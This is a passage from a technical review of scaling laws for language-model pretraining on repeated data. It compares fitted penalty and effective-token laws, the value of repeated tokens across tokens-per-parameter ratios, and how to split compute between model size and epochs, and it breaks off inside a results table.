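On FineWeb, the one-parameter law has P = 0.023. The four-parameter fit gives δ = 1.675, κ = 1.345 and γ = 0.636, so doubling the number of repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2 and doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the unique tokens while keeping the number of epochs the same divides it by 1.8. (In this version P is 3.3 × 10^−7, but it means little on its own because it changes whenever the exponents do.)

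The FineWeb experiments comprise 153 runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. The 81 runs with repeated data cover a narrower range, from 25 to 500 million parameters and from 50 to 800 million unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version of the same collection. They also refitted all the laws to 158 of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. The table gives R² for the runs with repeated data:

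| Law | Constants for repetition | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Muennighoff and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective tokens | 1 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Effective tokens and parameters | 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Penalty, one parameter | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, two parameters | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Penalty, four parameters | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The two-parameter version lets the penalty grow as a power of N/U, which hardly improves the fit. The penalty law does far better than effective tokens on FineWeb even when each has a single constant, so its advantage there doesn't come from having more constants to adjust. The advantage is much smaller on Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, but those runs are the fairer test of the penalty's form because Lovelace and colleagues chose that form before looking at them.

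### The penalty for one model

Take a model with 250 million parameters that trains for eight epochs on 200 million unique tokens. The one-parameter penalty is

0.023 × 7 × 250/200 ≈ 0.20 nats

and the four-parameter penalty is 0.135 nats, with an uncertainty of about 0.014. The gap of 0.07 nats is far larger than that uncertainty, so the simple law can be well off for a particular run even though it fits the whole set closely. Most of the difference comes from how the two laws spread the harm over the epochs, as the same model shows at other epoch counts:

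| Epochs | Loss if every token were fresh | Penalty, one parameter | Penalty, four parameters | Predicted loss, four-parameter penalty | Predicted loss, effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 0 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 12 | 2.98 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 3.11 |
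| 16 | 2.92 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The simple law overestimates the penalty for the first few repeats and underestimates it for the last ones. Under the four-parameter law, the penalty is almost zero for the second epoch and about ten times as large for the sixteenth. The effective-token formula, fitted to the same runs, agrees with the four-parameter law to within 0.04 nats up to eight epochs, but the loss it predicts keeps falling after the four-parameter law's prediction has started to rise. By 16 epochs the two predictions differ by a third of a nat.

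The best epoch count is where one more epoch adds as much penalty as it saves in the data term. For the one-parameter law, setting the derivative to zero gives

R^(1+β) = (βB/P) × U^(1−β)/N

which is 8.4 epochs for this model. The four-parameter law gives 7.9, so the two versions agree closely on when to stop and less closely on what the repetition has cost by then. In the formula, the best epoch count falls as N^(−0.70) when the data set stays the same. If the data set grows in proportion to the model, it falls only as N^(−0.30).

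The penalty is the difference between a measured loss and a predicted one, so one weakness of this method is that any error in the prediction ends up in the penalty. The 500-million-parameter model, for example, went through 400 million tokens 16 times, for a total of 6.4 billion, but its longest run on fresh text had only 1.5 billion. Its predicted loss therefore depends on extrapolating the fresh-text law to about four times as many tokens.

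### An independent test against fresh text

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided that extrapolation by training the fresh-text runs as well. They trained five models, with 23 to 361 million parameters excluding embeddings, on web text from Common Crawl. They used seven training lengths for each model, from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter (TPP), and ran each length with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs. Of the 175 runs, 140 repeated data, and each of these has a counterpart with the same model, the same number of training tokens and no repeats.

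The difference between the two losses followed a single variable:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)N_total/U

N_total is the number of parameters including embeddings, so z is the number of repeats divided by the unique tokens per parameter. P multiplies the same quantity in the one-parameter law. Because the exponent is 1.07, the excess loss is nearly proportional to z. The fit has an R² of 0.96 on the 113 runs whose excess loss was above 0.002 bits per byte, the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong trusted.

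Once z was known, knowing model size added almost nothing. This holds only if N includes embeddings, which make up 53% of the smallest model and 15% of the largest. Leaving them out understates z, most of all for the small models, which makes size appear to have its own effect.

Chai and Xiong could compare 80 of the repeated runs with a one-epoch run on the same amount of unique text. In 21 of them, about a quarter, the model ended up worse than if training had stopped after the first pass. These were all 15 runs with 16 epochs at 20 TPP or less, four runs with eight epochs at 5 TPP, and two runs with 16 epochs at 50 TPP, whose loss rose by at most 0.02 bits per byte. The largest increase was 3.21 bits per byte. For comparison, the smallest model had a loss of 1.28 after one pass at 5 TPP.

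A formula that counts each repeated token as worth between 0 and 1 fresh ones cannot reproduce these 21 runs, because the highest loss it can predict is that of a single epoch, when the repeats are worth nothing. The same limit applies to the law of Qin and colleagues, in which the saturation constant varies with model size and data. When Chai and Xiong fitted a law of this kind to all 175 runs, its typical error was 13%, against 3% with an added penalty. The steep rises in loss pushed the fitted data exponent β up to 1.04, although the fresh runs alone give 0.19. The fit therefore got some fresh runs wrong too, predicting 1.79 bits per byte for one that scored 1.28.

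How often the loss rises depends on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, whereas Qin and colleagues tuned it, which probably kept the loss from rising in many of their runs. The choice of optimiser mattered less. For a model with about 59 million parameters and 3.2 billion training tokens, replacing fresh text with 32 epochs on 100 million tokens raised the loss by 0.75 bits per byte with Muon and by 0.61 with AdamW.

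### Larger models on the same text

If the unique text stays the same, z grows in proportion to N_total, so a larger model should pay more for each repeat and reach its best epoch count sooner. Chai and Xiong trained eight models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters on the same 1 billion unique tokens, with a separate full run for every epoch count. For the five largest, the loss turned upward within 32 epochs:

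| Parameters (approximate, without embeddings) | Unique tokens per parameter | Best epoch count | Change in loss from 1 to 32 epochs (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 | −0.09 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 | −0.06 |
| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 | −0.01 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | +0.19 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 | +0.50 |

The three smallest models, with 14, 31 and 59 million parameters, showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs. Over the range in the table, the best epoch count is roughly 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51. It therefore declines somewhat more slowly with model size than in the one-parameter law, where the exponent is −0.70.

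*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), the study most often cited for the view that larger models are more sensitive to repetition, has the same design. Xue, Fu and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in gaps in a text. Each run used about 34 billion training tokens, either from one pass over fresh text, from 64 epochs on 537 million tokens, or from 256 epochs on 134 million. The larger models lost more accuracy when the text repeated.

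At each epoch count, the three T5 models shared the same unique text. With 64 epochs, z is about 26 for the smallest model (roughly 220 million parameters) and about 350 for the largest (roughly 3 billion). The result is therefore what we would expect from the formula, though the numbers don't carry over exactly to a different kind of model scored on accuracy. Xue and colleagues also found that the harm depended on the number of parameters but not on the amount of computation, which is consistent with z containing N but not compute. Their experiment provides little evidence about training for only a few epochs, because even the milder case had 64.

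A more recent paper, *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, reports results consistent with this. In its runs, 80% of the training text came from a fixed set of 100 million specialised tokens, repeated as needed, and the rest was general web text. On Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical collection, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes over the specialised text than with eight. A model with 520 million parameters did better with eight passes, which took half as many training tokens, and its loss was about half a nat lower than with 16 in each of 12 paired comparisons.

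Choosing the epoch count on a small model can therefore be a serious mistake if a larger model will train on the same text. In the same paper, training a 520-million-parameter model for the number of epochs that worked best at 80 million parameters raised the loss by 0.85 nats on medical text from PubMed and by 2.5 nats on court opinions.

Better tuning reduces the harm from repetition, but the harm still grows with model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight decay for each model. They compared the best losses on 100, 200 and 300 million unique tokens with those on 400 million. Under the three-term law, these gaps would be the same for every model, but in the experiments they widened as the models grew.

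Xu and colleagues describe this with a different law, in which model size and unique data jointly limit what the model can learn. It fitted their runs better than the three-term law or a law with effective tokens and parameters. Their law gives the best loss a developer can reach after tuning, whereas a penalty law gives the loss for a particular recipe and number of epochs. A developer might therefore use Xu and colleagues' law to choose a model size, but would still need a penalty law to decide how long to train it.

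### Text that grows with the model

Chai and Xiong then trained models of seven sizes, from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, for up to 12 epochs on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. On Common Crawl text, the best epoch count stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 across these sizes. On code from GitHub, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

With U/N fixed, z at a given number of epochs changes only because embeddings take up a smaller share of larger models. N_total is 2.1 times the non-embedding count for the smallest model and 1.08 times for the largest, so z falls by about half. That should let large models train for more epochs. But further training also helps less when the data set is larger, so under the one-parameter law the best number of epochs falls slowly as model and data grow together. The two effects are small and oppose each other, so it is not surprising that one source shows almost no trend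 and the other a slight decline.

The result supports the ladder in *Tune the Baseline First*, which gives smaller models proportionally smaller data sets. If four epochs are best for a small model, roughly four should be best for a larger one, provided that the amount of unique text grows with the model.

In a further experiment, Chai and Xiong measured how much repetition raises loss compared with equally long training on fresh text. They trained models of five sizes, from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, at 20 TPP, and took half of the training tokens from a subset that each model saw eight times. On web text, repetition raised loss by 0.032 bits per byte for the smallest model and by 0.022 for the largest, about a third less. On code, the increase was 0.034 for the smallest model and 0.027 for the largest, about a fifth less.

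The shrinking share of embeddings accounts for most or all of this decline. It lowers z by over a third between the smallest and largest models, and Chai and Xiong predicted from this that the cost of repetition would fall by 22 to 39%. The range is wide because the cost grows more slowly with z when only part of the text repeats. A concurrent study by Li and colleagues, cited in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, also fixed the tokens per parameter and found that the preferred amount of repetition rose slightly with model size.

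These studies therefore agree more than their headline claims suggest. A larger model needs fewer epochs than a smaller one if both get the same text, and about as many if its text increases in proportion to its size.

### How far the constants carry over

The same form of penalty has fit several sets of runs, but its size varies a lot. With the same models and training settings, Lovelace and colleagues found P = 0.0218 on FineWeb-Edu, within about 5% of the FineWeb value. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, they found 0.0029, about an eighth as much. Assuming 4.2 bytes per token, Chai and Xiong's coefficient of 0.0203 bits per byte is about 0.06 nats per token, more than twice the FineWeb value. One likely reason is that Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay.

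Researchers also disagree about whether size matters once z is known. If a developer doubles both the parameters and the unique tokens and keeps the number of epochs the same, the one-parameter penalty doesn't change, and neither does the excess loss in Chai and Xiong's main experiment. The four-parameter penalty rises by 40% with the FineWeb constants. In a second set of runs by Chai and Xiong, on a mixture of seven sources, the excess loss at a given z fell by 27% with each doubling of N_total. Training settings may partly explain the disagreement, since Lovelace and colleagues used one learning rate for all model sizes, while Chai and Xiong adjusted it in their main experiment.

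Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model provides a rough check of these laws at a larger scale. Training it for four epochs instead of one raised its loss by 0.012 nats. The one-parameter law with FineWeb constants predicts an increase of 0.014, the four-parameter law 0.038, and Chai and Xiong's formula about 0.033. All three predictions are small, in line with the four-epoch rule, but the law that fits the small models best predicts about three times the increase measured in the large one.

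Extrapolating to much smaller data sets can go wrong too. Chai and Xiong combined effective tokens with a penalty in z and fitted the resulting law to their runs on a billion or more unique tokens. They then tested it on models with 45 and 185 million parameters, trained on only 50 and 206 million unique tokens respectively. The law predicted that loss would be 0.37 and 0.14 bits per byte lower after 12 epochs than after one. The measured loss was higher after 12 epochs for both models, by 0.06 to 0.59 bits per byte depending on the model and the source.

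### Different costs at the same tokens per parameter

Since U = D/R, the variable z can also be written in terms of TPP:

z = R(R − 1)/TPP × N_total/N

Ignoring the difference between N_total and N, Chai and Xiong's formula gives these values:

| Epochs | z at 20 TPP | Excess loss at 20 TPP (bits per byte) | z at 200 TPP | Excess loss at 200 TPP (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
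| 4 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.29 | 1.2 | 0.025 |

TPP alone therefore does not determine how much repetition adds to the loss. At 20 TPP, the increase ranges from barely measurable after two epochs to 0.29 bits per byte after 16. Because R appears almost squared, doubling the number of epochs at a fixed TPP multiplies the increase by about five or more. With more epochs, each repeat follows more earlier ones, and there is less unique text to train on.

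The same arithmetic applies to the earlier ladder at 20 TPP with only 20 billion unique tokens, where the 1-billion-parameter model trains for one epoch and the 10-billion-parameter model for ten. For the larger model, z is 4.5. With the C4 constants, its loss would be 0.38 nats lower than the smaller model's if all its text were fresh. Repetition would raise its loss by 0.10 nats according to the one-parameter law, about 0.30 according to Chai and Xiong's formula and 0.57 according to the four-parameter law, which is enough to make it worse than the smaller model. The four-epoch check on the 8.7-billion-parameter model favours the lowest of these estimates, but all three come from fits to models with no more than 500 million parameters.

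## How the value of a repeat changes with tokens per parameter

Excess loss measures what a developer gives up by reusing text when fresh text is available. A developer who has run out of fresh text needs to know how many fresh tokens the repeats can replace. A second epoch replaces almost as many as it contains, at any number of tokens per parameter (TPP). Later epochs replace fewer, and researchers disagree about how TPP affects them. Chai and Xiong measured repeats keeping their value longer at high TPP, while a law fitted by Qin and colleagues predicts that they lose it sooner.

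### Reading the value off a fresh-text curve

Chai and Xiong define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U_eq is the run's effective tokens. The numerator is the number of fresh tokens the repeats replaced, and the denominator is the number of repeated tokens. If η is 1, repeats were as good as fresh text. If η is negative, the model ended up worse than one trained on the same text once.

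One of their examples is a model with 59 million parameters that trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens and reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte. They also trained this model once on each of four amounts of fresh text, from 6 to 50 billion tokens, and fitted a power law to the four losses. The curve reaches 1.0308 at 46.2 billion tokens, so

η = (46.2 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 0.85

This estimate is imprecise. One pass over 50 billion fresh tokens gave a loss of 1.0296, only 0.0012 lower than the repeated run's, and Chai and Xiong treat differences below 0.002 as noise. Raising or lowering the repeated run's loss by 0.002 would change η to 0.63 or 1.12. The value of a repeat is hardest to measure in heavily overtrained models, because more text barely lowers their loss.

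η is an average over all the repeats, so it hides the decline from one epoch to the next. When the 59-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion unique tokens, η was 0.95 after two epochs and 0.81 after four. The three repeats in the longer run replaced 2.43 billion fresh tokens. If the first of them replaced 0.95 billion, the other two were worth about 0.74 each. For a model with 1 billion parameters and the same text, η was 0.94 and 0.59, which leaves only about 0.4 for each of the last two epochs.

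### Values from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter

The most systematic values come from a grid of 175 runs in which Chai and Xiong varied model size, tokens per parameter and epochs. Each of the five model sizes has its own fresh-text curve. Chai and Xiong extended these curves with one-epoch runs on as little as 0.3 tokens per parameter, to match the small amounts of unique text in the runs with many epochs, and interpolated between neighbouring runs.

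A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text at every ratio from 5 to 300 TPP. These are the least precise values in the grid, because the differences in loss are close in size to the noise, but separate runs gave similar results. With 1, 2 or 4 billion unique tokens, a second epoch lowered the 59-million-parameter model's loss 95 to 100% as much as the same number of fresh tokens did. On five kinds of text, including books and code, the figure was 98 to 101%.

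With more epochs, the number of tokens per parameter (TPP) mattered a lot. At eight epochs, the value of a repeat was zero or negative at 5 TPP, but about 0.65 at 300 TPP. Model size mattered much less. At eight epochs or more, the values for the five model sizes were within 0.10 of one another at each TPP.

The half-value epoch count, at which repeated tokens are worth on average half a fresh one, follows

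half-value epoch count ≈ 2.7 × TPP^0.24

| TPP | Formula | Measured, five model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | 4.0 to 5.5 | 4.0 to 5.3 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| 300 | 10.6 | 10.0 to 11.8 |

The formula matches the 35 measured counts with a typical error of 8%, and adding a term for model size barely changes the fit. The counts at 5 and 10 tokens per parameter are rough because there are no runs between four epochs, where η is about 0.6, and eight epochs, where it is at most 0.1.

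TPP includes the repeats, so a developer cannot use this formula directly before choosing the number of epochs. Substituting TPP = R × U/N and solving for R gives a version that depends only on the unique text and the model:

half-value epoch count ≈ 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32

With 5 unique tokens per parameter, repeats fall to half value at about six epochs, and with 20, at nine or ten. Training beyond that point can still help. For the 127-million-parameter model with 7.9 unique tokens per parameter, the formula puts the half-value point at about seven epochs, but the model's loss kept falling until about 15.

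These counts are much lower than the 25 epochs implied by Muennighoff and colleagues' token formula with R* near 15. Their correction for excess parameters removes part of the difference. With it, η is 0.47 after 16 epochs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 5 billion unique tokens. That is still more than twice as many epochs as Chai and Xiong's formula gives for the same model and text. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

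### Why more text per parameter helps

If the number of epochs stays the same, doubling TPP also doubles the unique tokens per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's grid, this cuts the excess loss from repetition by about half. The benefit of fresh text also shrinks, but by only 12%, based on the data exponent of 0.19 that they fitted to the one-epoch runs. The excess loss is therefore a smaller fraction of the benefit of fresh text, so η rises.

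The half-value epoch count grows slowly with TPP because excess loss increases almost as the square of the number of epochs. If a developer accepted the same excess loss at every TPP, the permitted number of epochs would grow roughly as the square root of TPP. Half value is a stricter standard at high TPP, where fresh text lowers loss less. By Chai and Xiong's formula, the excess loss at half value is about 0.025 bits per byte at 20 TPP and about 0.006 at 300. An overtrained model can therefore have very little excess loss even when a repeat is worth only half a fresh token.

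Two laws from other runs imply the same trend. For a given model and number of epochs, the four-parameter penalty of Lovelace and colleagues falls faster than the benefit of fresh text as unique text increases. In Muennighoff and colleagues' full law, η at four epochs is 0.70 for a 1-billion-parameter model with 5 unique tokens per parameter, and 0.91 with 20 or more. The second law is weaker support because the difference in η comes entirely from its formula for excess parameters.

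### A proof for linear regression

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, studied the question in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They define the effective reuse rate as U_eq/U, the factor by which a data set would have to grow for one epoch to match R epochs on the original. In terms of η,

reuse rate = 1 + η(R − 1)

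A reuse rate of 4 after four epochs therefore means that the repeats were as good as fresh data.

Their main theorem covers noisy data with a fixed number of inputs, all of which vary enough to be learned. It assumes the best constant learning rate for each run. As the data set grows, there are two cases:

- If R is much smaller than log U, the error above the minimum is proportional to log(RU)/(RU). It depends only on the total number of examples processed, so the reuse rate is close to R.
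- If R is much larger than log U, the error is proportional to 1/U and no longer depends on R. The noise in the U examples sets a limit that more training on them cannot remove.

A single pass needs on the order of U × log U fresh examples to reduce its error to 1/U. Unlimited epochs on U examples are therefore worth about log U times the data set, multiplied by a constant, and this multiple is the maximum reuse rate. The constant is a quarter of the ratio of the inputs' average variance to their smallest variance.

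Yan and colleagues also analysed noise-free data in which some features are far rarer than others, as some words are in a language. In this case, the limit comes from features too rare to appear in the data set, and the maximum reuse rate grows as a power of U. They measured an exponent of 0.279 in a simulation for which the theory predicts 0.286.

The logarithm in the main theorem depends on the learning rate being constant. With a suitable decaying rate, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, so the maximum reuse rate stays bounded as the data set grows. Since most developers lower the learning rate during training, the theorem alone is a weak reason to expect that large text collections can usefully be repeated for more epochs.

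Yan and colleagues therefore tested language models as well. They trained a model with 331 million parameters, of which 117 million were not embeddings, for 100 epochs on each of five data sets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. The learning rate was constant, and a single pass over 200 billion tokens served as the fresh-text curve. They recorded the epoch at which the reuse rate fell to 75% of the number of epochs, which corresponds to an η of about 0.7 here. It followed

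0.80 × log U + 5.21

with U in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, that is about 3.9 epochs for the smallest data set and 5.8 for the largest.

When Yan and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end of training, the coefficient rose from 0.80 to 2.35. The trend therefore persisted with a decaying rate, although the theory might suggest it would disappear. But the 2.35 is based on only four data sets, and for each one they fitted a curve with three constants to four losses.

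All of these runs used the same model size, so they cannot show whether the number of unique tokens matters in itself or only relative to the number of parameters. Either way, they support Chai and Xiong's finding that a given model can make better use of repeats when it is trained on more unique text.

### A law with the opposite trend

Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens. They kept the exponential formula for effective tokens but let the saturation constant vary:

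R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

The natural logarithm of K is 10.93. Both exponents are clearly negative, with 95% confidence intervals from −0.71 to −0.15 for the first and from −0.55 to −0.35 for the second. Doubling the unique text lowers R* by about a quarter, whether the model stays the same size or doubles too.

At 20 unique tokens per parameter, unlimited repeats can add at most about 19 times the data set for a model with 14 million parameters and 4 times for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to 3 billion parameters gives 2 times.

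Qin and colleagues recommend training until the repeats have contributed 90% of this maximum, which takes about 2.3 × R* repeats. They conclude that four epochs suit only models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, and that larger models or higher ratios should get fewer. This conclusion extrapolates to five times the size of their largest model. It is also approximate, since the constants printed in the paper give nearly six epochs at that size. Their standard differs from the one behind the usual four-epoch rule. At their recommended stopping point, a repeated token has been worth only 0.39 of a fresh one on average.

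### Where the two results conflict

The two teams define tokens per parameter differently. Chai and Xiong include repeats, while Qin and colleagues count only fresh tokens, so their ratio is U/N. Extra epochs on the same text therefore raise the first ratio but not the second. At a fixed number of epochs, the two ratios are proportional, yet one team finds that repeats gain value as the ratio rises and the other finds that they lose value, so the different definitions don't explain the disagreement.

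Under the exponential formula, the average value reaches one half after about 1.6 × R* repeats. Qin and colleagues' law can therefore be converted into half-value epoch counts and compared with Chai and Xiong's formula. For a model with 370 million parameters, ignoring any difference in how the teams count parameters, the results are:

| Unique tokens per parameter | Half-value epochs, Chai and Xiong | Half-value epochs, Qin and colleagues |
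|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 21 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 15 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 11 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 28 | 10.6 | 7.7 |

The two estimates nearly agree at 20 unique tokens per parameter. They differ most when text is scarce, which is also when overfitting is worst.

This pattern points to weight decay as a likely cause. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, while Qin and colleagues tuned it from 0.1 to 1.6 and found that runs with more repetition needed more. Lovelace and colleagues report that a weight decay of 1.0 reduces overfitting by about 70%. Strong weight decay should therefore raise the value of repeats most at low ratios, which could flatten or even reverse the trend Chai and Xiong measured. Weight decay does not obviously explain why repeats should keep losing value once text is plentiful.

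Batch size may have contributed too. Qin and colleagues used about 2.1 million tokens per batch in every run, so one epoch on their smallest data set took about 14 steps. A model that has taken so few steps benefits from taking more, whether or not the text is new. This would make repeats look almost as good as fresh text when the data set is small. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that batch size could affect η, but neither team tested whether it does.

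### Measured curves and fitted laws

The teams also obtained η in different ways. Chai and Xiong read it off measured losses for each model size. Qin and colleagues fitted a single three-term law to the one-epoch runs of all sizes and solved it for the effective tokens that would reproduce each repeated run's loss. As they note, any error in the fitted law becomes an error in η, and some of their values exceed 1 as a result.

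Errors in the one-epoch fit can cause large errors in the inferred number of effective tokens. The fit's typical error is 4.3% of the loss. For a model with 370 million parameters and 5 unique tokens per parameter, an error of that size changes the inferred number by 20 to 30%. At 50 unique tokens per parameter, the same error can lower it by a third or raise it by two thirds. Random errors would average out over many runs, but if the fitted law is slightly wrong in the same direction at high ratios of tokens to parameters, it could create a false trend.

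The conversion from loss to tokens also depends heavily on the data exponent β, which Qin and colleagues' runs determine only loosely. Their estimate was 0.30 when they fitted all 356 runs, 0.44 after they dropped the 15 that fitted worst, and 0.48 after they dropped 30.

When Chai and Xiong tried the same kind of inversion on their own grid, the rise in value with TPP disappeared, and they found no consistent trend in either direction. Their test shows that inverting a fitted law can hide a real trend, but it did not reproduce the decline that Qin and colleagues report. That decline also matters to the fit, because removing the dependence on U/N from the formula for R* raised the prediction error in the logarithm of the loss from 0.020 to 0.025.

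The conflict may also arise because η at a given epoch count is an average, while R* is a limit. More unique text could help the first few repeats keep their value and still reduce what unlimited repeats add as a multiple of the data set. The exponential formula doesn't allow both effects, because one constant governs them. But the difference between an average and a limit can explain only part of the conflict, since the individual values that Qin and colleagues inferred also fall as U/N rises at a fixed number of epochs.

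### Data-set size and model size

Writing U/N out in Qin and colleagues' formula gives

R* = K × U^(−0.42) × N^0.01

so for a given data set the maximum hardly depends on the model. Their law therefore says that larger data sets can be repeated less, the opposite of what Yan and colleagues found. Qin and colleagues nevertheless cite that proof as complementary to their own work, because they take its N to be model size. In Yan and colleagues' paper, N is the number of examples.

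The formula also implies that the gap in loss between two data sets, each repeated as often as is useful, is almost the same for every model size. But in the tuned runs of Xu and colleagues, these gaps widened as the models grew. This is evidence against the fitted law even in the strongly regularised setting it was designed for, although the confidence intervals on its exponents allow for some effect of model size.

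Evidence is mixed on how the value of a repeat changes when the model and its text grow together. Qin and colleagues find that repeats lose value, and the four-parameter penalty of Lovelace and colleagues also grows. Chai and Xiong find almost no change in the half-value epoch count.

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) find a slight trend the other way. They trained models of several sizes, all at the same ratio above 100 TPP. Each model saw fresh web text mixed with specialised text (code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text) that was repeated for one to seven passes. In all four fields, larger models did best with slightly more passes over the specialised text. The best number of passes hardly changed when they quadrupled the amount of unique specialised text, whereas Qin and colleagues' law predicts a 44% drop in R*. The comparison is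 indirect, because each additional pass also replaced some fresh web text.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to repeat Chai and Xiong's grid with weight decay tuned for each run and read the value of repeats off measured fresh-text curves. Neither team did both. The evidence suggests that repeats gain value as unique text per parameter increases when weight decay isn't strong, but the direction is still uncertain when it is. The two teams' formulas also give very different values at the sizes developers use. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 70 unique tokens per parameter, repeats reach half value at about 14 epochs when extrapolating from Chai and Xiong's formula, and at about three when extrapolating from Qin and colleagues' law.

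## Dividing compute between model size and epochs

Once a developer has used all the available text, extra compute can buy a larger model or more epochs. Training compute is about 6NRU, so when U is fixed, the budget determines the product of parameters and epochs:

N × R = C/(6U)

With 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of epochs is 6.7 billion. This is enough to train a model with 2.2 billion parameters for three epochs, or one with 670 million for ten. Muennighoff and colleagues favour more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models. Chai and Xiong recommend increasing both at about the same rate until the loss stops improving. The three recommendations are similar at small compute budgets but differ widely at large ones.

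### The case for more epochs

In the effective-token and effective-parameter formulas, excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, because the constant is 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for tokens. Suppose a model is six times the best size for a single pass over its data and has trained for six epochs. By the formulas, the next parameter is worth 39% of one in a model of the best size, while the next repeated token is worth 72% of a fresh one. More of the extra compute should therefore go to epochs.

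Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on three fixed data sets. They trained 93 models on 100 million unique tokens, 34 on 400 million and 37 on 1.5 billion, with different combinations of size and epochs. On 100 million tokens, the lowest loss was less than half the single-pass loss. It came from models with roughly 20 to 60 times the 7 million parameters that would be best for a single pass, trained for roughly 20 to 60 epochs. A model with 146 million parameters, about 20 times the single-pass size, did best at 59 epochs. On all three data sets, the best runs put more of the extra compute into epochs than into parameters.

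They then checked the advice at a larger scale, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. The three-term law with the C4 constants, which treats repeated tokens as fresh, gave an optimum of 8.7 billion parameters and seven epochs. Their own law gave 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs. The model with 27% fewer parameters reached a lower loss and would also take less compute to run.

The smaller model also had a higher average benchmark score, 25.9 against 23.5, but each configuration was run only once and most of the gap comes from two small, noisy tasks. On HellaSwag, which is less noisy, the smaller model scored 38.1 and the larger one 37.5.

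Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same law to Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. For the same compute, the law's optimum is 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs, which would raise tokens per parameter (TPP) from under 4 to 34. Nobody trained that smaller model. The ordinary three-term law, at 20 TPP, would already give a model less than half of Galactica's size, so most of the suggested reduction is unrelated to repetition.

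### The case for larger models

An added penalty for repetition changes the calculation. In the one-parameter law of Lovelace and colleagues, the penalty is P(R − 1)N/U. Since NR is fixed by the budget, this equals

P × (C/(6U²) − N/U)

At a given amount of compute, a larger model therefore has a smaller penalty, because it trains for fewer epochs. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives the best split:

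β × B/D^β = α × A/N^α + P × N/U

Without the last term, this is the usual condition for fresh text. That term means the best run has a larger model and fewer tokens per parameter than it would if all the text were fresh.

The four-parameter version favors larger models and fewer epochs even more strongly, because its penalty grows faster with the number of repeats than with the number of parameters. Doubling the model size and halving the number of epochs lowers the penalty by at least a fifth. Above a certain compute budget, the best number of epochs under this law starts to fall. For 500 million unique tokens, it drops from five at 10^19 FLOPs to three at 2 × 10^19 and two at 3 × 10^19.

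To test the advice, Lovelace and colleagues trained the configuration that each of three laws put at the optimum. Parameters include embeddings:

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | TPP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Three-term, repeats counted as fresh | 280 million | 12 | 11 | 25.31 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Effective tokens and parameters | 500 million | 7 | 3.6 | 23.91 |
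| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Four-parameter penalty | 700 million | 5 | 1.8 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | Three-term, repeats counted as fresh | 390 million | 8 | 10 | 18.95 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | Effective tokens and parameters | 550 million | 6 | 5.5 | 18.65 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | Four-parameter penalty | 700 million | 5 | 3.6 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Three-term, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 7.2 | 20.44 |
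| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Effective tokens and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 3.7 | 19.34 |
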